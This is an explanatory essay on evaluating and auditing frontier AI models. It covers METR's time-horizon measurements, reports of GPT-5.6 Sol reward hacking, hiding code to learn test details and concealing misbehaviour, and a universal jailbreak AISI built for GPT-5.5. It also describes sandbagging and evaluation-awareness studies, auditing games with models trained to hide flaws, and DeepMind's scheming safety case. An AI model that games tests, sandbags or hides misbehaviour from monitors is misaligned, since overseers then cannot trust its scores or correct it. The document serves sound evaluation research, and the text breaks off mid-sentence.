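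A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the rate on any one task can differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs of one task are therefore far from six independent observations.

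The human times are also probably longer than a professional who already knew the project would need, because METR's testers, who have about five years' experience on average, start each task with no background knowledge of it. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours.

The measure is least reliable for the strongest current models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Finding the point where a model succeeds half the time requires enough tasks that are hard for it, and few of the existing tasks are hard for strong models.

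### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The following month, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct, a simple harness in which a model alternates between reasoning and action. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

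METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

Assuming a 40-hour working week, the estimates range from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half working years.

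The curve shows why the estimated horizon depends so much on a few runs. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed on 41% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours on 94%. If the test set had five such tasks with six runs each, the first model would succeed about 12 times and the second about 28. Rescoring 16 runs would move the results on those tasks from one total to the other.

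Each way of scoring cheating relies on a doubtful assumption. If METR marks it as failure, it will underestimate a model that took a shortcut on tasks it could have done honestly. If METR marks it as success, it credits the model with software skills it never used. Breaking into a test environment is also a skill, and one that would interest an attacker, but these tasks were meant to measure something else. Discarding the runs treats the rest as a fair sample, but a model may cheat most where honest work is hardest. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

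Any cheating that METR missed would also have made the 11.3-hour figure too high, so even that isn't a secure lower bound. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The judgement is reasonable, but it is a different kind of evidence from a measurement because it relies on scores that METR didn't produce and assumes that Sol follows the trend. An evaluation is supposed to be able to detect models that depart from the trend.

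METR had already encountered a milder form of this problem with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the model's estimated time horizon was at first about 13 hours, but fell to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of about two for GPT-5.4 and more than twenty for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In November 2026 METR released an updated set of measurements. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations,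 and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks like this are harder to cheat at because there is no hidden answer to find, but they need expert human scorers, who are slower and may disagree.

### Faults in the test

Cheating is one of five hazards that OpenAI asks evaluators to look for. OpenAI calls it reward hacking, a term that covers any shortcut that earns a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure. Some of the other hazards lower scores, so a measured score may be too high or too low.

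| Hazard | Effect on the score | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | Review runs and rescore them |
| Contamination: the model has seen the tasks or can look up the answers | Too high | Use private or new tasks; check whether the model can reproduce their details |
| Broken tasks | Too low if a task is impossible, too high if it exposes the answer | Inspect tasks, repair them and run them again |
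| Refusals | Too low | Report how many runs the model refused |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Read the model's reasoning; test it when it has a reason to underperform |

OpenAI says broken tasks are common enough for evaluators to treat them as a standard risk. A task may be impossible because a file is missing, or because the scoring program requires a detail that isn't in the instructions. In a coding test, the code's version history may contain the fix the model is supposed to write.

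Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible as written, they make little difference to the score of a model that gets 30%. But no model can legitimately score more than 90%, so a score of 95% would suggest cheating or contamination rather than skill. Once scores pass about 85%, an evaluator would learn more by examining the tasks that models still fail than by testing another model on them.

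The analysis can also be faulty. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its published time horizons. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can look for such errors.

### The harness and the version tested

A harness can greatly affect how capable a model looks, even when every task is sound. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which keeps the important information from a long session when there isn't room for all of it.

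OpenAI advises choosing the harness according to the claim. To compare two models, evaluators should fix the tasks, scoring, budget and harness (or a small set of harnesses) in advance. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the best harness a capable user would reasonably have. METR's time horizons are comparisons, so METR keeps to a few standard harnesses, and it retested models when it moved to a new testing framework. However, a standard harness may not suit a particular model, so the resulting figure may be well below the most the model could do.

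The budget matters in the same way. OpenAI suggests that evaluators report the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. Suppose an attack on a company's network succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $50. An attacker who can keep trying should expect to pay

$50 / 0.05 = $1,000

for each success. A 5% success rate sounds low, but many criminals could afford $1,000.

Evaluators must also decide whether to test the released model or an unrestricted version. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and an unrestricted version, which METR calls "railfree". The unrestricted version is the right one for measuring capability, but its results describe the released product only if an attacker can get past the safeguards.

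AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that bypassed the safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the method into each conversation and kept it there across turns. If AISI had only typed in harmful requests, it could have concluded that the safeguards resisted simple prompting, but it would have learned little about whether they could stop a determined expert.

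Testing the model without safeguards gives an idea of how much damage an attacker could do after getting past them, and attacking the released version gives an idea of how hard they are to get past. The bank's risk committee would need both results to judge how much protection the safeguards add.

### Models that recognise a test

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review written for governments by more than 100 experts, concludes that reliable safety testing of general-purpose AI before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release.

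Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. As OpenAI describes the experiment, Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that a high score might lead its developers to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of one set of questions and 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples.

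A model with no tendency to sandbag would answer correctly in this experiment, but so would a model that sandbags elsewhere and behaves well whenever it recognises a test of honesty. The correct answers therefore do little to distinguish the two in roughly half the samples. They are better evidence in the other half, although a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it.

Access to the reasoning text, often called the chain of thought, is one of the main improvements since Barnett and Thiergart wrote. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. Black-box tests lack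 this kind of argument for adequate elicitation, but the argument works only as long as the reasoning text reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against the chain of thought, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents and OpenAI shared them. METR thought that more serious tendencies, such as a systematic effort to gain power, would probably have been discovered too.

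That argument has a weak point, because catching clumsy concealment doesn't show how much skilful concealment went unnoticed. The incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR recognises the problem and says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A clean test record would then need supporting evidence from inside the company, which METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't provide.

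Other researchers look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activations instead of its text. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) studied 11 small models whose weights are public. Manek used 203 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about an evaluation and one about deployment, and calculated the average difference between the activations they produced in each model. This difference served as a probe, a simple way to measure a pattern inside the network. Manek then tried the probe on 400 new descriptions of tests and deployments, and separately asked each model to classify them.

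The probe usually separated the two groups better than the model's own answers did. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, the probe scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, while 51% of the model's usable answers were correct. If this holds more widely, evaluators who only read a model's output will underestimate how much information the model contains about being tested.

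Manek's results need caution because the score and the percentage are different measures, and because Manek reports the probe's best layer for each model on the same 400 items, which favours the probe. That Llama model also gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items. A probe may find a pattern that has no effect on what the model does. Bigger models didn't consistently do better. In the Gemma 2 family, the probe's score fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest. All 11 models are far weaker than those that worry METR, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of a method than as evidence about frontier systems.

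Before relying on a test, evaluators could use the method to check whether it looks artificial to a model. Santos-Grueiro's bound gives them a reason to check, since a model's behaviour can't differ much between tests and use if nothing it observes distinguishes the two. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who fears that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they don't believe anyone is watching.

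### From test tasks to ordinary work

A model that doesn't cheat and doesn't notice it is being tested may still do worse in ordinary work than on the test. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve vague requests, other people and work that can't be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

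The gap may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam finds that on real work, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

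Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam derived the longer figures from a general index of AI capability, because METR hadn't measured the models directly. The times are also for different people. An employee who knows the project may finish in an hour what takes METR's newcomer most of a day, and Naam notes that this alone could account for a factor of up to ten. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. But even correcting for a factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four times.

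Barnett and Thiergart warn that tests can underestimate a model, while Naam argues that they overestimate it. Both can be right because they are making different claims. An attacker can try a hundred times and needs only one success, so a model with a low average success rate may still be seriously dangerous. The bank, however, needs its agent to be right nearly every time, in code that METR's testers have never seen. A long time horizon should make the bank more worried about what a misused agent could do to its payments software, but not much more confident in the agent's routine maintenance.

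### Why evaluators still run them

Evaluations are still useful. Nobody knew about the password in the settings file until the bank's evaluator ran tests, and AISI found its jailbreak through similar work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI, doubts that we can learn much from results about behaviour outside the settings tested. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

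Evaluations are also easy to repeat. Once METR has built a task and timed people on it, it can run every new model on the same task within weeks and so notice changes that no single test would reveal, such as the rise in cheating. A developer can fix a fault and run the test again, as the bank did.

Evaluators often have too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test the Astra model before its release. It received four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that companies often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice.

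If a model does something dangerous on the third day of testing, the evaluator has found a real capability, and another month of testing wouldn't change that. But an evaluator who sees nothing dangerous in four days has little basis for saying that the model can't do it, because elicitation takes longer than that. Short evaluations therefore provide the weakest support for the conclusion a company most wants to draw before a release, which is that its model lacks dangerous capabilities.

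### What an evaluation report should contain

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, says that a report should state whether the evaluation supports a claim about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. The report should describe the tasks and the exact system tested, including the harness, tools and safeguards. It should give the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money, and explain how the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities. It should also explain how they checked for cheating, contamination, refusals and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases changed the score.

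These requirements are sensible, and they would have helped readers of GPT-4 Turbo's original 5% result a great deal. OpenAI has an interest here because its own models are evaluated. It asks evaluators who measure those models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own product. This should prevent them from underestimating a model by using a poor harness, but a baseline chosen by the developer can't replace a harness that outsiders designed to find the model's weaknesses. The playbook also doesn't cover how to evaluate propensity, so it doesn't help determine whether the bank's agent would try to get round the gate unprompted.

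Barnett and Thiergart go further in *Declare and Justify*. They want regulators to require a published list of the assumptions behind an evaluation, with a justification for each one and a review by outside experts. They say development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol meets much of OpenAI's standard because it gives all three estimates and explains why they differ. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, METR's admission that it couldn't measure Sol's time horizon reliably could have halted the model's development.

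## Experiments that vary the auditor's access

When evaluators find nothing wrong with a commercial model, nobody can check whether they missed something, because nobody knows what flaws the model has. To avoid this problem, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how many find it. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, and the exercise an auditing game.

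If the researchers also hand over sound models, they can count false alarms. An auditor's verdict is hard to interpret without both counts. Suppose that one coding agent in 100 has a hidden flaw, and that the bank's auditor uses a method that flags 80% of flawed agents but also 50% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 agents, the method would flag 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 4,950 of the 9,900 sound ones. The chance that a flagged agent really has a flaw is then

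80 / (80 + 4,950) ≈ 1.6%

The bank already put the chance at 1%, so it has learned almost nothing. If the method had the same detection rate but a lower false-alarm rate, flagging only 1% of sound agents, the chance would be about 45%.

### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the founding argument for letting auditors do more than query a system. They sort access by what auditors can see and do, and each kind lets auditors answer questions they otherwise couldn't.

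With black-box access, an auditor can find out whether the model misbehaves on a particular input. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or the model's raw reasoning text. Reasoning text, which METR used in its evaluation of GPT-5, can help an auditor work out why the model gave an answer.

An auditor with fine-tuning access can train the model further to find out whether it has abilities it never shows. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but a small number of new training examples can bring those abilities back. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, although a company can offer it online without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. They use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run any process on a model but not copy it.

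Full white-box access covers weights, activations and gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the output, so auditors can use it to search methodically for inputs that cause failures. With activations, they can test what information the model has. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. Using queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples of the model not doing this. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. Casper and colleagues think that if the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence than such examples that the model won't pander. The auditor would still need to rule out that the classifier failed because it was weak.

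Casper and colleagues call access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. Brundage and colleagues add governance records and interviews with staff. With this material, auditors can investigate where a flaw came from and whether the company knew about it. They can also choose better tests. For instance, if they learn that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data, they know which social biases to look for.

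### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries aren't enough. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors choose by rules of thumb and miss unusual failures. Auditors who can only query a system can't examine its safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match what produced the answer. Casper and colleagues think white-box audits find more problems even in a system that the public will only query. People found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one.

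*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box auditing as the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box methods work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and provide concrete evidence about the system under audit. The paper goes too far in treating the results as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, since some models recognise tests. But it is right that an auditor who studies only documents or internals may never see what the system does.

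The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues still want auditors to ask questions, and the other paper does not settle when auditors need stronger access. Most of the case for white-box access is about the techniques it makes possible, but only an experiment can show whether auditors who have those techniques catch more flaws.

### Searching for a hidden objective

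Several later experiments build on a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this objective. Four human teams looked for the objective without knowing it in advance, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Marks and colleagues also introduced a way to question such a model, in which the auditor prompts it to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

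Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate. By the usual statistical method, the result is compatible with any true rate from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, and the game included no sound models designed to draw false alarms. The teams couldn't play again once they had learned the answer.

To make their experiment repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 flawed models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flatter the user, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

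The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then attacked each model until its responses revealed the behaviour, rewrote those responses to remove anything revealing, and trained the model on the rewritten versions. For half of the models they used a stronger method that also penalised the original responses.

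The auditing agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
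| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second AI model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only black-box access. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training. When the concealment training was stronger, these tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

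In some cases an internal tool made a large difference. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features and labels each one in words. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs when it could write the start of the model's answers.

These rates are generous because the agent had ten guesses. An auditor who reported ten flaws to a company, nine of which did not exist, would not have done a good job. All 56 models are flawed and the agent must always guess, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a model that has none.

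### When auditors don't use what they have

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where an auditor has good evidence but still misses the flaw. The agent never used the plain version of the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. For this model, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

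Extra information can also distract the agent. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent then investigated them. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, and they think the gap may narrow with more capable ones.

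Internal tools can also be credited with finding something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. To separate the two, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed its own hidden rule, based on one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to explain it falsely, and a third learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

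When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools improved the auditor's accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, gave no reliable benefit. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements over the gradient-based tools.

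Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let I be the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from past decisions and explanations. The best possible auditor's accuracy can then rise by at most

√(I/2)

If I is 0.005, the tool can add at most five percentage points, however much of the model it reads. The analysis suggests that many tools mainly detected which facts were in the input and what their values were, which the auditor could already see. Gradients did better because they indicated which facts affected the decision.

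### Counting false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they performed worse in tests than they could. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two, then another 80 with permission to train the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each of those two models and at most 50% to each of the other three.

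| Model | What it was | Suspicion before training access | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound copy of a small model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

Before it had training access, the auditing team caught one of the two guilty models and accused all three sound ones. It missed the other guilty model, Cedar, and wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. With training access, the team caught Cedar but missed the other guilty model, and it accused two of the three sound ones. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its suspicions because the rules required high figures, but its ranking of the models was also poor.

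Cedar escaped detection at first because its makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, which made its mistakes look natural. The auditors also became suspicious of Yew, which was only a copy of their trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a larger model to be more capable, and Yew wasn't. An AI system that helped them read transcripts cited Baobab's score of 49.9% as possible evidence of sandbagging because it was so close to half.

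The auditors had good evidence from inside Cedar, where a deception probe gave high readings across many tasks. But double negatives also set the probe off in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors couldn't tell how far to trust it. Taylor and colleagues say that relying more on the probe would have led to somewhat better predictions.

The auditors had the most success when they trained a model on one correct solution to a test problem and checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's score jumped on many tests. But Baobab also gained ten percentage points on a science test, so the auditors continued to suspect it. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks, where it would have raised the score by 35 points.

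Five models and one team are too few to estimate an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. The result also depends on how hard the models' makers tried to mislead the auditors. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models and flagged none of the three sound ones. In the main game, the makers gave the sound models odd behaviors to confuse the auditors. This was a harsh test, but commercial models also behave oddly, and an auditor has to be able to tell odd behavior from signs of deception.

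In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained a second model to imitate a suspect model's answers to ordinary chat prompts. The copy tends to pick up knowledge of the hidden behaviour more readily than the tendency to conceal it. Using 14 of the AuditBench models, they asked the originals and the copies about themselves under three different sets of instructions. On average, the originals revealed the hidden behaviour in 4%, 7% and 22% of answers. The copies revealed it in 16%, 40% and 65%, measured at the stage of training when they did so most often.

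More confessions made auditing easier. Under the most direct instructions, an AI auditor that saw three random answers identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 78% of attempts with the copies and 38% with the originals.

Prasanna and colleagues tested whether the copying itself produces false confessions by training a copy of a sound model. They gave the copy the most direct instructions and checked its answers against each of the 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, it appeared to confess at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two the figure was 16.5%, mainly because a model pressed to name a secret goal often invents one about keeping users engaged or promoting its maker. The judge that produced these rates knew which behaviour to look for, so they are a guide for an auditor following up a specific suspicion, such as an employee's tip, but not for one searching without a lead.

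The method also needs an early version of the suspect model, from before the later stages of training, because the improvement largely disappeared when the copy started from a different base model. Outsiders rarely have that access. The improvement was also much smaller for the AuditBench models with stronger concealment training.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

A detection rate from an auditing game applies to planted flaws. It would carry over to a commercial model if natural flaws were about as hard to find, but there are reasons to think they could be easier or harder.

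Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a model intensively on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small, readable part of the model, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose flaw developed gradually across its training. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag directly, without reasoning about when to do so. A model that had to plan its sandbagging might reveal this in its reasoning text, or it might adapt to the auditors and resist them. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing model organism reliably uses strategy to evade audits, so none of these games tests the case that worries them most.

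Planting a rule can also damage the model and make a tool look worse than it is. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models. On average, they scored 86% as high as the original model on ordinary conversation, and many of those trained to answer only "yes" or "no" could say little when asked for a reason. The researchers planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered the most general ability. In another collection of 19 altered models, it again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, but they suggest that damage to the models caused some of the logit lens's failures in Pando.

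Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used experiments to establish known answers about flaws that nobody had planted. They had an AI investigator look through models' responses to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

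Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of the agents could also use one of three tools that read activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. One of these, which Karvonen had helped to develop, was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Agents with a tool predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. This held for agents from three model families, even after another AI model spent a night trying to improve how they used the tools. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two. An automatic judge found an explicit statement of cause in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

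This is a good reason not to assume that a tool that succeeds in auditing games will also find flaws that arise on their own. It doesn't prove that the tools would fail to find a natural hidden objective, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering an unknown flaw, and the agent could already see the behaviour in the conversation.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They list known problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that split, duplicate one another or change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can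 create false confidence. An auditor who finds a feature labelled "deception" still has to establish that it affects what the model does.

An auditor with fine-tuning access could at least measure how often an audit procedure detects flaws in the system under audit, by planting several known flaws in copies of that system and running the procedure on each. The false-alarm rate would be harder to measure, because it requires a flawless copy for comparison and nobody can be sure that even an untouched copy is flawless. Sheshadri and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their models kept any odd behaviour the original model already had, so an agent could report a real problem and get no credit.

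## Assurance cases and what outside review finds in them

Even an auditor who knew how often every tool misses a flaw would still have to explain why the results show that a system is safe enough for a particular job. An assurance case is a written version of that explanation, set out so that other people can check each step. In April 2026, a team of outsiders published a review of an assurance case about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google DeepMind. Several of the faults they found were unrelated to the model's test scores.

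### From reactors to language models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aerospace, car making, health care and high-rise building management later adopted it. Safety cases are part of a style of regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its design meets it. The operator starts the case when development begins and updates it until the system is retired.

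AI researchers borrowed the idea partly because of this record. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

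### The parts of a case

A common notation for AI safety cases is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which lays out a case as a tree with the main claim at the top. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence establishes facts that a reader can trust, such as test results. An argument is the rule that takes the reader from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. The bank's case might have these parts:

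| Part | In the bank's case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent will get an unapproved change into the payments software less than once in five years |
| Sub-claims | Every change to the payments folder goes through the gate; the gate holds each change until an engineer accepts it; engineers read what they accept |
| Argument | If all three sub-claims hold, unapproved changes will be rarer than the limit |
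| Evidence | The 60 clean runs, the gate's design and a sample of past approvals |
| Defeater | The agent could alter a shared library outside the payments folder |
| Confidence | How sure the risk committee can be of the top claim, given the doubts that remain |

All three sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false, because the agent could go through the shared library. The bank's evidence would be fine, but its argument would rest on the false assumption that the folder is the only way in. Under CAE, authors therefore write a "side-warrant" for each argument, which justifies treating the sub-claims as enough to establish the top claim.

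A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. The bank would have one if it found an unapproved change to the live software in the logs. An undercutting defeater takes away support for a claim that may still be true. If the bank learned that its scoring program had crashed during half of the 60 runs, the gate might still be sound, but the runs would be much weaker evidence of it. More testing can restore support for an undercut claim. A rebutted claim is wrong as it stands, so the bank would have to change the claim or the system.

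Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, in a 2021 manifesto. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Authors record each doubt as a defeater and try to resolve it. If they can't, they assess the remaining risk, and someone has to accept it. They judge confidence in the top claim only after checking that the argument is valid, because a high percentage doesn't justify confidence if the argument is invalid.

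Assurance 2.0 also has "theories", which are reusable accounts of an assurance method and the conditions under which it works. The rule of three could be one, and an author who used it would have to show that the test runs were independent and resembled real use.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way. Their argument does not require them to prove that the model's goals are good, which nobody knows how to do. It needs only two premises:

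- **Necessity:** to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
- **Inability:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

Situational awareness here means knowing facts about language models and about one's own deployment, being able to use those facts, and seeking out new ones. With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is

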